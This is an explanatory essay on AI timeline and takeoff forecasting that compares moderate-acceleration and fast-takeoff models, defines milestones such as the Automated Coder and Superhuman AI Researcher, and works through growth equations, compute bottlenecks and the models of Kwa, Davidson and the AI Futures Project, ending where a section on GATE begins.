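# Moderate-acceleration and fast-takeoff models of AI timelines: choosing a baseline and updating it

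## What an AI timeline forecast states, and how moderate and fast models differ

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Forecasters give it as a probability distribution over dates, such as a certain chance by the end of 2027 and a higher one by 2030. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level machines in 2010, based on the number of operations per second that a human brain performs. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Later forecasters used the computing power needed to train such a system, and then trends in what systems can do. Lifland, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025) trace that history in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* before presenting their own model.

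Recent forecasts focus on when AI systems will be able to do AI research and what happens then. If AI systems can do this research, they will speed up the development of their successors, but forecasters disagree about how far that speed-up will go. Much of the public work comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group whose forecasters include Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Eli Lifland. The group published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, a mathematical model of the same process in December 2025, and revised forecasts during 2026.

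### Three patterns of growth

In a trend-continuation model, a measure of AI capability keeps growing at its past rate. In a moderate-acceleration model, AI speeds up AI research, but limits such as a shortage of chips for experiments, or ideas that get harder to find, keep the later milestones years apart. In a fast-takeoff model, each improvement shortens the wait for the next one so much that the later milestones follow within about a year.

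To see how the patterns diverge, suppose a quantity stands at 1 today and takes six months to double for the first time. Its doubling time can stay at six months, fall by 10% once a year, or fall by 10% at every doubling.

| Time elapsed | Doubling time stays at 6 months | Doubling time falls 10% each year | Doubling time falls 10% at each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 | 4 | 4.3 |
| 2 years | 16 | 19 | 29 |
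| 3 years | 64 | 103 | 415 |
| 4 years | 256 | 692 | about 40,000 |
| 5 years | 1,024 | about 5,700 | no finite value |

The last column ends as it does because each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting with 6 months, then 5.4, then 4.86. After *n* doublings the elapsed time is 60 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months, which never exceeds 60, so infinitely many doublings would fit into five years. No real process does this, because physical limits flatten the curve at some point, and the AI Futures Project includes such a limit in its model. If the doubling time falls only once a year, the curve also steepens, but it stays finite at every date.

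After one year the three quantities are 4, 4 and 4.3. No measure of AI capability is precise enough to tell those apart, so an early choice between the models has to rest on arguments about the mechanism. Kokotajlo took this view of takeoff in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. He expected little evidence either way over the following year and thought that disputes about how to model the process mattered more than the values of its parameters. Waiting for clear data also uses up time. In the table, the fast case differs clearly from the others by the third year, but by then it has less than half of its time left.

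"Moderate-acceleration" and "fast-takeoff" are working labels for ranges of outcomes, not for camps of modellers. A single model can produce both. Simulations with the AI Futures Project's model range from a takeoff lasting several months to an acceleration that stalls until more computing power is available. The outcome depends on the model's parameters, above all on whether successive doublings get shorter or longer.

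### Timeline and takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI gets from one milestone to another, usually from the automation of AI research to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. It is separate from the timeline. One forecaster may expect AI to take over all coding in 2028 and reach superintelligence in 2036, while another may expect the same milestones in 2038 and 2039. The second forecaster has a later timeline but a much faster takeoff.

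It is disputed whether early arrival and fast takeoff go together in practice, but they tend to in the AI Futures Project's model. Among simulations in which a very strong AI coder arrives in 2027, 35% had steeper feedback than the group's earlier, more aggressive model, compared with 17% of all simulations. This is partly because some parameter values make automation more powerful both before and after that point. Chip supply adds to the effect. A reader experimenting with the model found that changing one setting lengthened the time between full coding automation and superintelligence from 2.7 years to more than four. The modellers attributed most of the increase to full coding automation arriving later, around 2040, when computing power grows more slowly.

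Kokotajlo doubts the correlation, although it comes from his own group's model. Part of him thinks that a late takeoff should be extremely fast, because vast amounts of computing power will have accumulated by then and the first methods to cross the threshold will use it inefficiently, leaving much room for improvement. The disagreement is over whether takeoff speed depends more on how fast computing power is still growing when takeoff begins or on how much already exists, and nobody has data on that.

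A forecaster can even revise the two in opposite directions, as Lifland did in January 2026 (AI Futures Project, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, 2026). He placed full coding automation about a year and a half later than the model's output, to allow for errors and omissions in the model. He placed AI that matches top experts at nearly everything about a year and a half earlier than the output, because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

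### Fixing the milestone

A forecast date means little unless the forecaster says which event it refers to. The event is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything. But people define AGI so differently that the AI Futures Project has largely dropped the term from its forecasts and uses a sequence of narrower milestones.

The lowest main milestone is the Automated Coder (AC). AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) places it at the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The model defines an AC more exactly as an AI that, if it appeared at a company today and could use 5% of the company's computing power, would on its own be as productive as all the human coders working without AI. This definition covers only coding, so a company with an AC may still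 need people to decide which experiments get scarce chips.

Research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and knowing what to conclude from them, separates the AC from the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). AI research no longer needs people once it reaches the SAR, which *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places roughly at the point where a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI.

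Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the best human specialists in almost every kind of cognitive work, not only AI research. In the AI Futures Project's hypothetical test, the system operates in today's world with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It must be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, though not all of them at once. The modellers describe their step from skill at AI research to skill at everything else as very rough, so a TED-AI date involves guesswork that an AC date does not.

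Forecasts can be misleading to compare even when both are for coding milestones. The forecasts that accompanied *AI 2027* used the "superhuman coder", an AI as productive as a company would be if it had 30 times as many coders, all as good as its best one and working 30 times as fast. The AC has a weaker efficiency requirement, so it tends to arrive sooner. A forecaster who made a prediction for the superhuman coder in 2025 and another for the AC in 2026 could seem to expect faster progress than before, even if their beliefs hadn't changed.

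Definitions vary more outside this group. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the definition as intellectual abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, which is far closer to TED-AI than to an AC. In 2020, Lifland gave a median of 2041 for "weakly general AI" on the forecasting platform Metaculus, and he thinks his date for AGI proper was probably later. In a 2023 survey, AI academics gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of human occupations. Machines of the first kind could presumably fill every job, so the 69-year gap mostly reflects how the questions were worded.

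Kokotajlo's own record, which the AI Futures Project published in January 2026, also uses different milestones for different dates. The 2030 date he gave in November 2020 refers to a "point of no return", and the 2027 date he gave in November 2023 refers to the automation of 99% of fully remote jobs. Only some of the other entries refer to AGI by name. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, listed in November 2026 what people may mean by timelines: a system with particular capabilities, an effect in the physical world, the point of no return, AI research with humans out of the loop, a visible takeover by AI, or the death of everyone. These events can be years apart, and some may never happen even if the others do.

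If one milestone includes another, their forecasts can be checked for consistency. Any company with a TED-AI also has, for practical purposes, an AC, so a forecaster can't coherently give TED-AI a higher probability than AC by the same date. Otherwise, two forecasts are comparable only if they concern the same milestone.

### The condition attached to a forecast

A forecast date also depends on human decisions, since governments may restrict development and a laboratory may hold back a training run. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project did not make clear whether its forecasts allowed for such slowdowns. Its supplementary notes implied that they did, but some of its authors explicitly assumed none. Since then, the group has forecast what will happen if development goes "as fast as is technically feasible", because it considers this more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns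 are.

The change matters in a year when laboratories have paused some of their own training. Suppose a forecaster gives SAR a 60% chance by the end of 2028 if nobody holds development back and a 20% chance if somebody does, and she puts the probability of a slowdown at 30%. Her overall forecast is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20%, or 48%. Anyone who quotes the 60% as an unconditional prediction overstates her confidence. If a slowdown happens and SAR doesn't arrive by the end of 2028, the 60% remains untested because its condition wasn't met. Similarly, a quarter without improvement on a capability measure is weak evidence against a fast model if the leading company kept its best system unreleased.

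The wording of the condition also matters. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues forecast SAR in 2027, assuming "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Read literally, the August condition would no longer hold if a laboratory stopped a training run for two weeks, but the November condition would. A forecaster who adopts either would do well to specify in advance how long and how widespread a pause must be to void the forecast. Mowshowitz left the condition open in his own November assessment, noting only that timelines become longer if laboratories or governments act together to slow frontier development.

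### Mode, median and mean

Even when two people agree on the milestone and the condition, they can summarise the same distribution with dates several years apart. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to arrival in 2027, 15% to 2028, 12% to 2029 and 10% to 2030, then 8, 6, 5, 4 and 4% to the next five years, and the remaining 16% to 2050. The mode, the single most likely year, is 2027. The median, the year by which the probability reaches one half, is 2030. The mean is almost 2033. If the forecaster moves the 16% from 2050 to 2075, the mean rises to almost 2037, but the mode and median do not change. If there is any chance that the milestone never arrives, the distribution has no finite mean. The median is therefore the safer summary. The mode in this example has an 80% chance of being wrong.

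Distributions for AI milestones nearly always have a steep rise on the left and a long tail on the right, because a milestone cannot arrive before today but can arrive decades later than expected. In an exchange with a reader, the AI Futures Project added that growth in computing power and research staff slows in the later years of the model, which spreads late arrivals over more years. Lifland's December 2025 forecast for AC had its 10th percentile in mid-2027, its median in mid-2032 and its 90th percentile in 2085. The gap between the median and the 90th percentile is more than ten times the gap between the 10th percentile and the median.

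*AI 2027* is the best-known case of readers missing this distinction. In the scenario, AI research automates itself in 2027, and many readers took the title as the team's central estimate. That year had been Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, Lifland recalled that Kokotajlo's median had moved later by publication, but that basically everyone on the team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years. Setting the story later would have required a lot of rewriting. Another co-author, the blogger Scott Alexander, told readers in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* to think of it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning there was about a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that quickly.

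When the AI Futures Project released its new model in December 2025, several newspapers reported that the authors had pushed back their prediction. The group replied in January 2026 that the articles compared an old mode with new medians or with the new model's output, and that some presented Lifland's parameter settings as Kokotajlo's view. Some also implied that the authors had once been confident of 2027. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had in fact moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, but measuring from 2027, the year in the title, makes the delay look about a year longer than it was. The group conceded that it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

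The January clarification also distinguishes the median arrival date from the arrival date with median parameters. To get the first, modellers run a simulation many times, drawing parameter values at random each time, and take the median of the resulting distribution. To get the second, which is quicker, they set every parameter to its median and run the model once. The answers can differ a good deal. For example, if a path has two independent steps, each equally likely to last one, two or six years, the median of each step is two years. Those medians add up to four years, but the median of the nine possible totals is seven. For the same reason, the median takeoff may not equal the median SAR date minus the median AC date.

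Either figure may differ from what the forecaster believes. An all-things-considered forecast is the model's output adjusted by its author for what the model leaves out. In December 2025, Kokotajlo moved the model's median for AC from 2029 to 2030 and widened the distribution on both sides. Calling both numbers "the AI Futures forecast" makes them seem to conflict, when the second is an adjustment of the first.

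### The measures behind the dates

None of the milestones can be measured directly, so forecasters track quantities they can estimate today and work out what level of each would correspond to a milestone such as an AC.

The time horizon is a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A model with a two-hour horizon at 50% succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that such benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks whose success can be checked mechanically, and that internal data from OpenAI and Google give much shorter horizons for real work. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, also say they do not know what horizon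 corresponds to an AC, or whether any finite horizon does.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI. Effective compute is the computing power used to train a model, multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms. If a new method halves the computation needed for a given level of performance, effective compute doubles with no added chips. The AI Futures Project links the two by assuming that every tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of ECI points.

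Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up the people who build it. Coding uplift covers software engineers, and labour uplift covers research and engineering staff as a whole. AI-attributable acceleration is the factor by which AI speeds up overall AI progress. It is smaller than labour uplift because researchers who work twice as fast still wait just as long for their experiments to run on the same chips. Lifland and colleagues stress that a given factor of acceleration is therefore a much larger effect than the same factor of labour uplift.

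## The feedback loop between AI and AI research

Research gets harder as people use up the easier ideas, so AI's help with research accelerates progress only if it outweighs that growing difficulty. The economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for this in 1995 for innovation in general, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI.

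### The condition for acceleration

Let S be software efficiency, the factor that better algorithms contribute to effective compute. The equation for its growth is

growth rate of S = c × R^λ × S^(−β)

Here R is research input, meaning the work of researchers plus the computing power for their experiments, and c is a constant that sets the starting speed. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how strongly growth responds to added input. It is usually below 1 because teams working in parallel duplicate some work. At λ = 0.5, quadrupling the input only doubles the growth rate. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 0.5, quadrupling S halves the growth rate unless R rises too.

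As long as people do the research, R grows because companies hire staff and buy chips. If AI does all of it, doubling S lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so R doubles too. With R proportional to S, the growth rate varies with S^(λ − β). The growth rate rises over time if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1 and falls if r is below 1. If r is exactly 1, the rate is constant and growth is exponential.

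If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, then r = 1.2. Each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, or about 1.07, so the next doubling takes about 93% as long. With λ = 0.4 and the same β, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last. If the first doubling takes six months in both cases, ten doublings (a gain of about a thousandfold) take 45 months at r = 1.2 and 84 months at r = 0.8. By then the doubling time is three months in the first case and a year in the second.

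An r above 1 is therefore not enough for a fast takeoff. At r = 1.2 and a first doubling of six months, the curve shoots up only after about seven and a half years. If automating research cut the first doubling to one month, that point would come after about 15 months, with r unchanged. A forecaster needs to know r, the starting speed, and the difference between the exponents λ and β. With λ = 0.06 and β = 0.05, r is still 1.2, but each doubling takes more than 99% as long as the last.

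### Compute as a limit on research

AI researchers, like human ones, need chips to test their ideas. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, proposes a rough formula for how labour and computing power (compute) combine:

R = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If compute is fixed and AI labour doubles when S doubles, research input rises only by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. The growth rate then varies with S^(0.55λ − β), and r must exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8, for growth to accelerate. At r = 1.2, growth accelerated without this limit but now slows, with each doubling taking about an eighth longer than the last.

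Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and finds both 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible for labour, which would put the threshold at 1.4 or 3.3. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Thomas Kwa assumes a labour share between 0.12 and 0.35, which puts the threshold between 2.9 and 8.3, though he calls his parameters educated guesses. The estimates probably differ partly because Greenblatt's exponent applies to staff who work faster, while Kwa's applies mostly to adding workers in parallel, which helps less.

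The threshold assumes that a company gets no new chips, but laboratories have kept adding them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, AI can speed up research considerably even if r is too low for the loop to run without new chips. The speed-up then depends on how fast companies can build data centres, and this is the usual route to moderate acceleration.

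Greenblatt's formula also assumes that more labour always helps, though less and less, however scarce compute is. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is 1 in his formula. If σ is above 1, clever researchers can largely make up for missing chips, for example by choosing better experiments or running smaller ones, while if it is below 1, extra labour soon stops helping. The table gives the research input for each value of σ when compute is fixed and labour starts with a weight of 0.55.

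| Labour multiplied by | σ = 2 (good substitutes) | σ = 1 (Greenblatt's formula) | σ = 0.5 (poor substitutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 4.8 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 12 | 6.5 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 35 | 13 | 2.2 |

In the last column, no amount of labour lifts research input above 2.2 times its starting level. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out when the feedback loop can make growth accelerate without limit. If σ is above 1, the original condition of r > 1 is enough. If σ is below 1, then whatever the value of λ, β must be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as research advances. A fixed team of human researchers alone could then set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

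The three columns are almost the same when labour doubles, so a company that measures the effect of modest uplift learns little about σ. Greenblatt trusts his formula only for increases of less than about thirtyfold.

### From labour uplift to faster progress

The same formula converts labour uplift into software progress. If AI helps a company as much as having its whole staff work four times as fast, software progress speeds up by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.1. Software progress at 1.7 times the old rate requires a labour uplift of about 2.6.

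These figures leave out the AI progress that comes from larger training runs. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of progress to algorithms and one third to training compute. Faster staff do not increase training compute, so a fourfold labour uplift speeds up overall progress by only about 1.75 times, and a 1.7-times overall speedup requires a labour uplift of about 3.7 times. With his alternative exponents, a fourfold uplift speeds up overall progress by between 1.3 and 2.1 times.

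Published conversions differ by more than that. Greenblatt's figures imply that overall progress doubles at labour uplift of about 5.3. He understands the AI Futures Project's model to require about 8. A note from METR (2026) on researcher uplift at Anthropic puts the figure at around 3.5. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model announced in April 2026, Anthropic reported uplift of about four and estimated that doubling progress would take roughly ten times as much, or about 40. Greenblatt doubts that 40-fold uplift, in his sense of the term, would only double progress.

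Some of this probably comes from ambiguity in the word "uplift". Staff may report that their current tasks would take four times as long without AI, but they would never have started some of those tasks without it. Quadrupling the number of employees would also speed up research much less than having the same people work four times as fast. Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that uplift from Mythos was about 1.55, which by his formula makes overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

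All these conversions hold compute fixed, but progress also speeds up if a laboratory gives its researchers more chips. Tadepalli (2026) raises this objection to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*.

### Human tasks, waiting time and data

Full automation of research is a strong assumption. Kwa's model uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI does a share f of the tasks in almost no time and people do the rest, output rises by a factor of at most 1/(1 − f). This limit is 2 when AI does half the tasks, 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%. Once AI does 90% of the tasks this quickly, getting faster at them adds almost nothing, so the loop continues only if each new system takes over work that people still do.

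*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this feedback loop in the growth equation. Better technology makes AI research labour cheaper to run and shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. The second effect keeps human labour from becoming a permanent bottleneck. The model leaves out limits on compute for experiments and training, so it describes when AI labour can replace human labour, but not whether there would be enough chips.

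AI may also improve some parts of the training process much more than others, which Cunningham and colleagues expect to cause growth spurts. If two processes each account for half the cost of training and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost falls by only about half, and further progress has to come from the other process. Some parts also have little room for improvement. If the code that runs on the chips already uses 50% of their capacity, it can become at most twice as efficient.

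Some steps take a fixed amount of time. When each experiment depends on the result of the one before, adding researchers doesn't let them run at the same time. If a third of a project's time is spent waiting for such results, even infinitely fast staff would finish it only three times as fast.

Training is the longest such wait. Many software improvements help the AI researchers only after the company uses them to train a new model, so a four-month training run limits how quickly those gains can feed back. But a company can use part of each gain to shorten the run. After a fourfold improvement in efficiency, it can train a model with four times the effective compute in the same time, or twice the effective compute in half the time. Retraining therefore slows an acceleration but doesn't set a fixed limit on it, as long as testing and other steps before deployment can get shorter too.

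It is less clear how far data would slow the loop. Cunningham and colleagues cite one view that most algorithmic progress is progress in data. To them, filtering the text for the first stage of training looks like a one-off gain, but AI could help produce the tasks and examples for later stages, which would make data another part of the loop.

### Estimates of r and of substitutability

Researchers don't observe λ and β directly, but they can estimate their ratio, r, by dividing the past growth rate of efficiency (S) by that of research input (R). This works when S grows at a steady rate, because the benefit of more research input then exactly offsets the growing difficulty of ideas, which happens only if S grows r times as fast as R.

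The most detailed study is by Erdil and colleagues (2024), and later papers take different numbers from it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites their estimate for computer chess, where the data are best, of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15 (a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 1.1). *GATE* (2025), a model of how automation affects the economy, uses a value of about 1.25 for software in several fields, including chess and computer vision. The two values are on opposite sides of 1, and both are well below the 1.8 that Greenblatt's exponents require with fixed compute. If they are roughly right for AI, the outcome depends mostly on whether labour can substitute for compute.

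Cunningham and colleagues cite the same study and Eth and Davidson (2025) for the narrower claim that past software discoveries do not make new ones so much easier that progress accelerates even when research effort is constant. This makes β positive, but does not establish whether r exceeds 1.

There are good reasons to doubt that the historical values would apply to automated research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that existing estimates for AI measure efficiency in training and ignore efficiency in running the finished model, which determines how many AI researchers a company can run. Compute also grew quickly during the period the estimates cover, and some research gains depend on compute. The transformer, the architecture behind current language models, brings large gains at high levels of training compute and small ones at low levels.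 An estimate that attributes such gains entirely to research will be too high for a world in which compute stops growing. According to Epoch AI, relaxing some of the statistical assumptions changes estimates of software progress by close to a factor of ten.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution (σ) using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 company-years in all. They found that compute per employee rose 2.58% for every 1% fall in the price of compute relative to wages, so σ is 2.58 and compute and labour are good substitutes.

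Their second version counts experiments near the size of the largest models instead of raw compute. Frontier models grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even as computation got cheaper. The estimate of σ is then −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments. This version therefore practically rules out a software-only explosion, which the first version permits using the same data.

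The data are too weak to decide between the two results. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. A wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had been constant, but Whitfill and Wu warn that changes over time could badly distort the second estimate. They also assumed that AI contributed nothing to research before 2025. Neither result comes from a company in which AI does most of the research.

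### The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues

Cunningham and colleagues avoid some of these problems by measuring the whole loop. They ask whether AI is strong enough for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which the growth rate keeps rising without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. Their condition is that the product of three quantities is above 1: the increase in research effort from a more capable model, the increase in capability from better algorithms, and r.

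They set r to 1, since estimates have both algorithmic efficiency and research input tripling each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which one more point corresponds to an efficiency gain of about 15%. With r at 1, research effort has to grow as fast as efficiency to keep the growth rate from falling, so each additional ECI point must raise research effort by at least 15%.

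To see how much each point has added in practice, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from the earlier model's time had not established that AI helped engineers at all. For the later period they used the fourfold uplift from the Mythos survey, a figure they consider very likely too high. Compounded over 16 points, that is about 9% per point. They concluded that feedback loops were "not currently strong enough to generate a self-sustaining acceleration", though apparently getting stronger.

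The 9% is also generous because uplift for staff raises total research effort by a smaller factor. With compute fixed and Greenblatt's exponent for labour, fourfold uplift gives only about 5% per point.

However, the 9% is an average over a period in which AI went from little use to a lot. If the entire fourfold uplift had come from the last eight points, each of them would have added about 17%, which is above the threshold. The threshold is uncertain too. The paper's literature review includes an estimate that efficiency across the whole development process improves tenfold a year. If research input still triples, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, so the published 9% would exceed it. An estimate of 2.5-fold a year for the first stage of training at frontier scale gives an r of 0.8 and raises the threshold to 18%.

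In a July 2026 note for METR (2026), two of the authors described the calibration as very loose and a first draft, and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calibration also leaves out the slower loop through the economy, in which better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips. If AI passes the threshold, Cunningham and colleagues think progress would more likely accelerate first in tasks with easily checked results, such as writing software, while broader abilities lag behind.

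The most uncertain quantity is how much a better model adds to research, and laboratories could help narrow it down by publishing how they divide spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. To measure how well compute and labour substitute for each other, Cunningham and colleagues propose giving teams randomly chosen amounts of each. It would be much cheaper for a company to ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with double the staff, double the compute, or double both. If the first two answers are small and the third is large, compute and labour are poor substitutes, and AI researchers will need many more chips to keep the feedback loop going.

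## Models that give moderate acceleration

A trend-continuation model projects the existing trend, which is useful to know before adding any feedback from AI to AI research. The model needs today's level of some measure, its past growth rate and the level that corresponds to the milestone. Suppose effective compute grows 13-fold a year, fivefold from better software and 2.6-fold from more chips. A milestone that needs 1,000 times today's effective compute is then 2.7 years away.

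AI can contribute to progress even when the growth rate is constant. While the trend was forming, researchers were already using AI, companies were hiring and buying chips, and ideas were getting harder to find. The past rate is the net result of all this. If AI already makes research staff 1.5 times as productive and later makes them six times as productive, their productivity rises fourfold relative to the trend. A forecaster who multiplies by six counts AI's past help twice.

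This model becomes a fast one if each doubling takes less time than the last. Trend continuation sets the change in doubling time to zero. Even without acceleration, takeoff can be quick if the milestones are close together. At 13-fold growth a year, milestones a factor of ten apart arrive within 11 months of each other.

### METR's eight-parameter model

Thomas Kwa's February 2026 note for METR, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, adds a deliberately weak feedback loop. Kwa wrote it in about 15 hours as a simpler counterpart to the AI Futures Project's model, with eight parameters instead of 33.

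| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | fivefold a year |
| Share of AI research tasks automated in January 2026 | 25–50% |
| Slowness of automation, 1/v | 1.5–4.2 |
| Difficulty of further software progress, β | 0.3–1 |
| Exponents on labour and compute added together, α + ζ | 0.8–1 |
| Labour's share of that sum | 12–35% |
| Growth of human staff | doubles each year until 2029, then 10% a year |
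| Growth of compute | 2.6-fold a year until 2029; from 2030, twofold a year, slowing to 1.25-fold by 2058 |

The loop starts with effective compute, which determines the share *f* of research tasks that AI can do. This share follows an S-shaped curve that approaches but never reaches 100%. The parameter *v* sets how steep the curve is. To move from 50% to 73% automation, effective compute must grow by a factor of e^(1/*v*), which is between 4.5 and 67 for Kwa's range of *v*.

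People do the remaining tasks, and by Amdahl's law automation multiplies the labour that goes into each of them by 1/(1 − *f*). Labour and compute together produce research, which improves software efficiency, S:

growth rate of S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(−β)

L is human staff and C is compute. Better software raises effective compute, which raises *f*, and the loop begins again.

METR's summary of the results gives late 2032 as the median date for more than 99% automation of AI research, but the same note later gives mid-2032. Most simulations also show AI becoming between 1,000 and 10,000,000 times as efficient by 2035, with research output 300 to 3,000 times as high. Most of these enormous gains need no acceleration, so they are possible even with the model's weak feedback. Growing fivefold each year for nine years gives a factor of about two million. Kwa's efficiency range corresponds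 to average growth of between 2.2-fold and sixfold a year, so "moderate" describes the path, and we can infer little from it about how powerful AI is at the end.

The equations show this more clearly when every input is in the middle of its range and compute growth falls to twofold in 2029:

| Start of year | Tasks automated | Research output (2026 = 1) | Software efficiency (2026 = 1) | Yearly growth of efficiency |
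|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 38% | 1 | 1 | 5-fold |
| 2029 | 89% | 16 | 80 | 4.3-fold |
| 2031 | 97% | 56 | 900 | 2.9-fold |
| 2033 | 99% | 190 | 7,000 | 2.6-fold |
| 2035 | 99.7% | 600 | 45,000 | 2.5-fold |

Research output rises 600-fold, yet software improves more slowly each year because the difficulty of further gains grows faster than research output. Automation only triples research output by 2035. It multiplies the labour available for each remaining task by about 180, but labour has an exponent of just 0.21. If AI's share of the work stayed at 38%, the extra chips and staff would still raise efficiency about 11,000-fold by then. If effective compute kept growing 13-fold a year, automation would reach 99% in the second half of 2031, earlier than in the model.

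A small enough β would produce a fast takeoff in this model. Near full automation, the share of work left to people shrinks in proportion to S^(−v), so with chips and staff fixed, the growth rate varies with S^(αv − β). Growth therefore speeds up by itself only if β is smaller than αv. In the middle of Kwa's ranges, αv is 0.07 and β is 0.65. Even at the ends most favourable to acceleration, αv is 0.23 and β is 0.3. The model also has no separate parameter for research taste, and Kwa accepts that takeoff could be faster if AI with superhuman taste made research far more efficient.

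Kwa is too confident in concluding, from this model and variations on the AI Futures one, that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or somebody deliberately slows it. In his sensitivity analysis, a β of 0.9 delays the median only to 2034, and slow automation alone pushes it past 2036 only if 1/v exceeds 3.6. Dates after 2036 mostly require both changes, which rarely occur together in simulations that draw each input independently. But a single mistake, such as overestimating how far benchmark gains carry over to real research, could make several inputs too optimistic at once. Past data can't resolve this, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

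### Davidson's compute-centric model

Tom Davidson combined many of these ideas in a model he published in draft in 2023 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He started from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, which estimated the computing power needed to train human-level AI partly by comparison with the human brain. Cotra had assumed that algorithms and hardware improve at steady rates, but Davidson made both respond to research spending and let AI do part of the research before it could do all of it.

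His most important inputs are the effective compute needed for AI that can do all cognitive tasks, and the gap between that amount and the amount needed for AI that can do 20% of them, weighted by economic value. His median for the first was 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms, and his best guess for the gap was a factor of 10,000. The time needed to cross the gap depends on how fast effective compute grows. He expected it to grow more than fivefold a year and thought growth could reach 100-fold. Crossing the gap takes 5.7 years at fivefold growth and two years at 100-fold.

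Assuming that AI able to do all cognitive tasks arrives by 2100, Davidson gave a 25% chance that AI would go from doing 20% of cognitive tasks to 100% in under one year, a 50% chance that it would take under three years and an 80% chance that it would take under ten. In his simulations, AI's help with research made this transition about 2.5 times as fast. He expected superintelligence less than a year after AI could do everything. The same beliefs thus led to both several years of moderate acceleration and a substantial chance of a fast takeoff, which is why both families of models descend from his.

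Takeoff is fast mainly when the gap is small. Lowering the full requirement also speeds up takeoff, since it leaves less room for a large gap. With a median requirement of 10^31 operations, Davidson's probability of a takeoff under one year rose from 25% to about 40%. But if the full requirement stays the same, a smaller gap means that useful AI arrives later and has less time to speed up research. Shortening takeoff by two years this way delays the arrival of AI that can do everything by about three years.

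Forecasters have since replaced the model's starting point, the compute needed for full automation, because nobody can observe it and comparisons with the brain leave it uncertain by many orders of magnitude. Kwa and the AI Futures Project start instead from estimates of what AI does now and how quickly it is improving. *GATE* still uses Davidson's gap, in a model of the whole economy.

### Epoch AI's GATE

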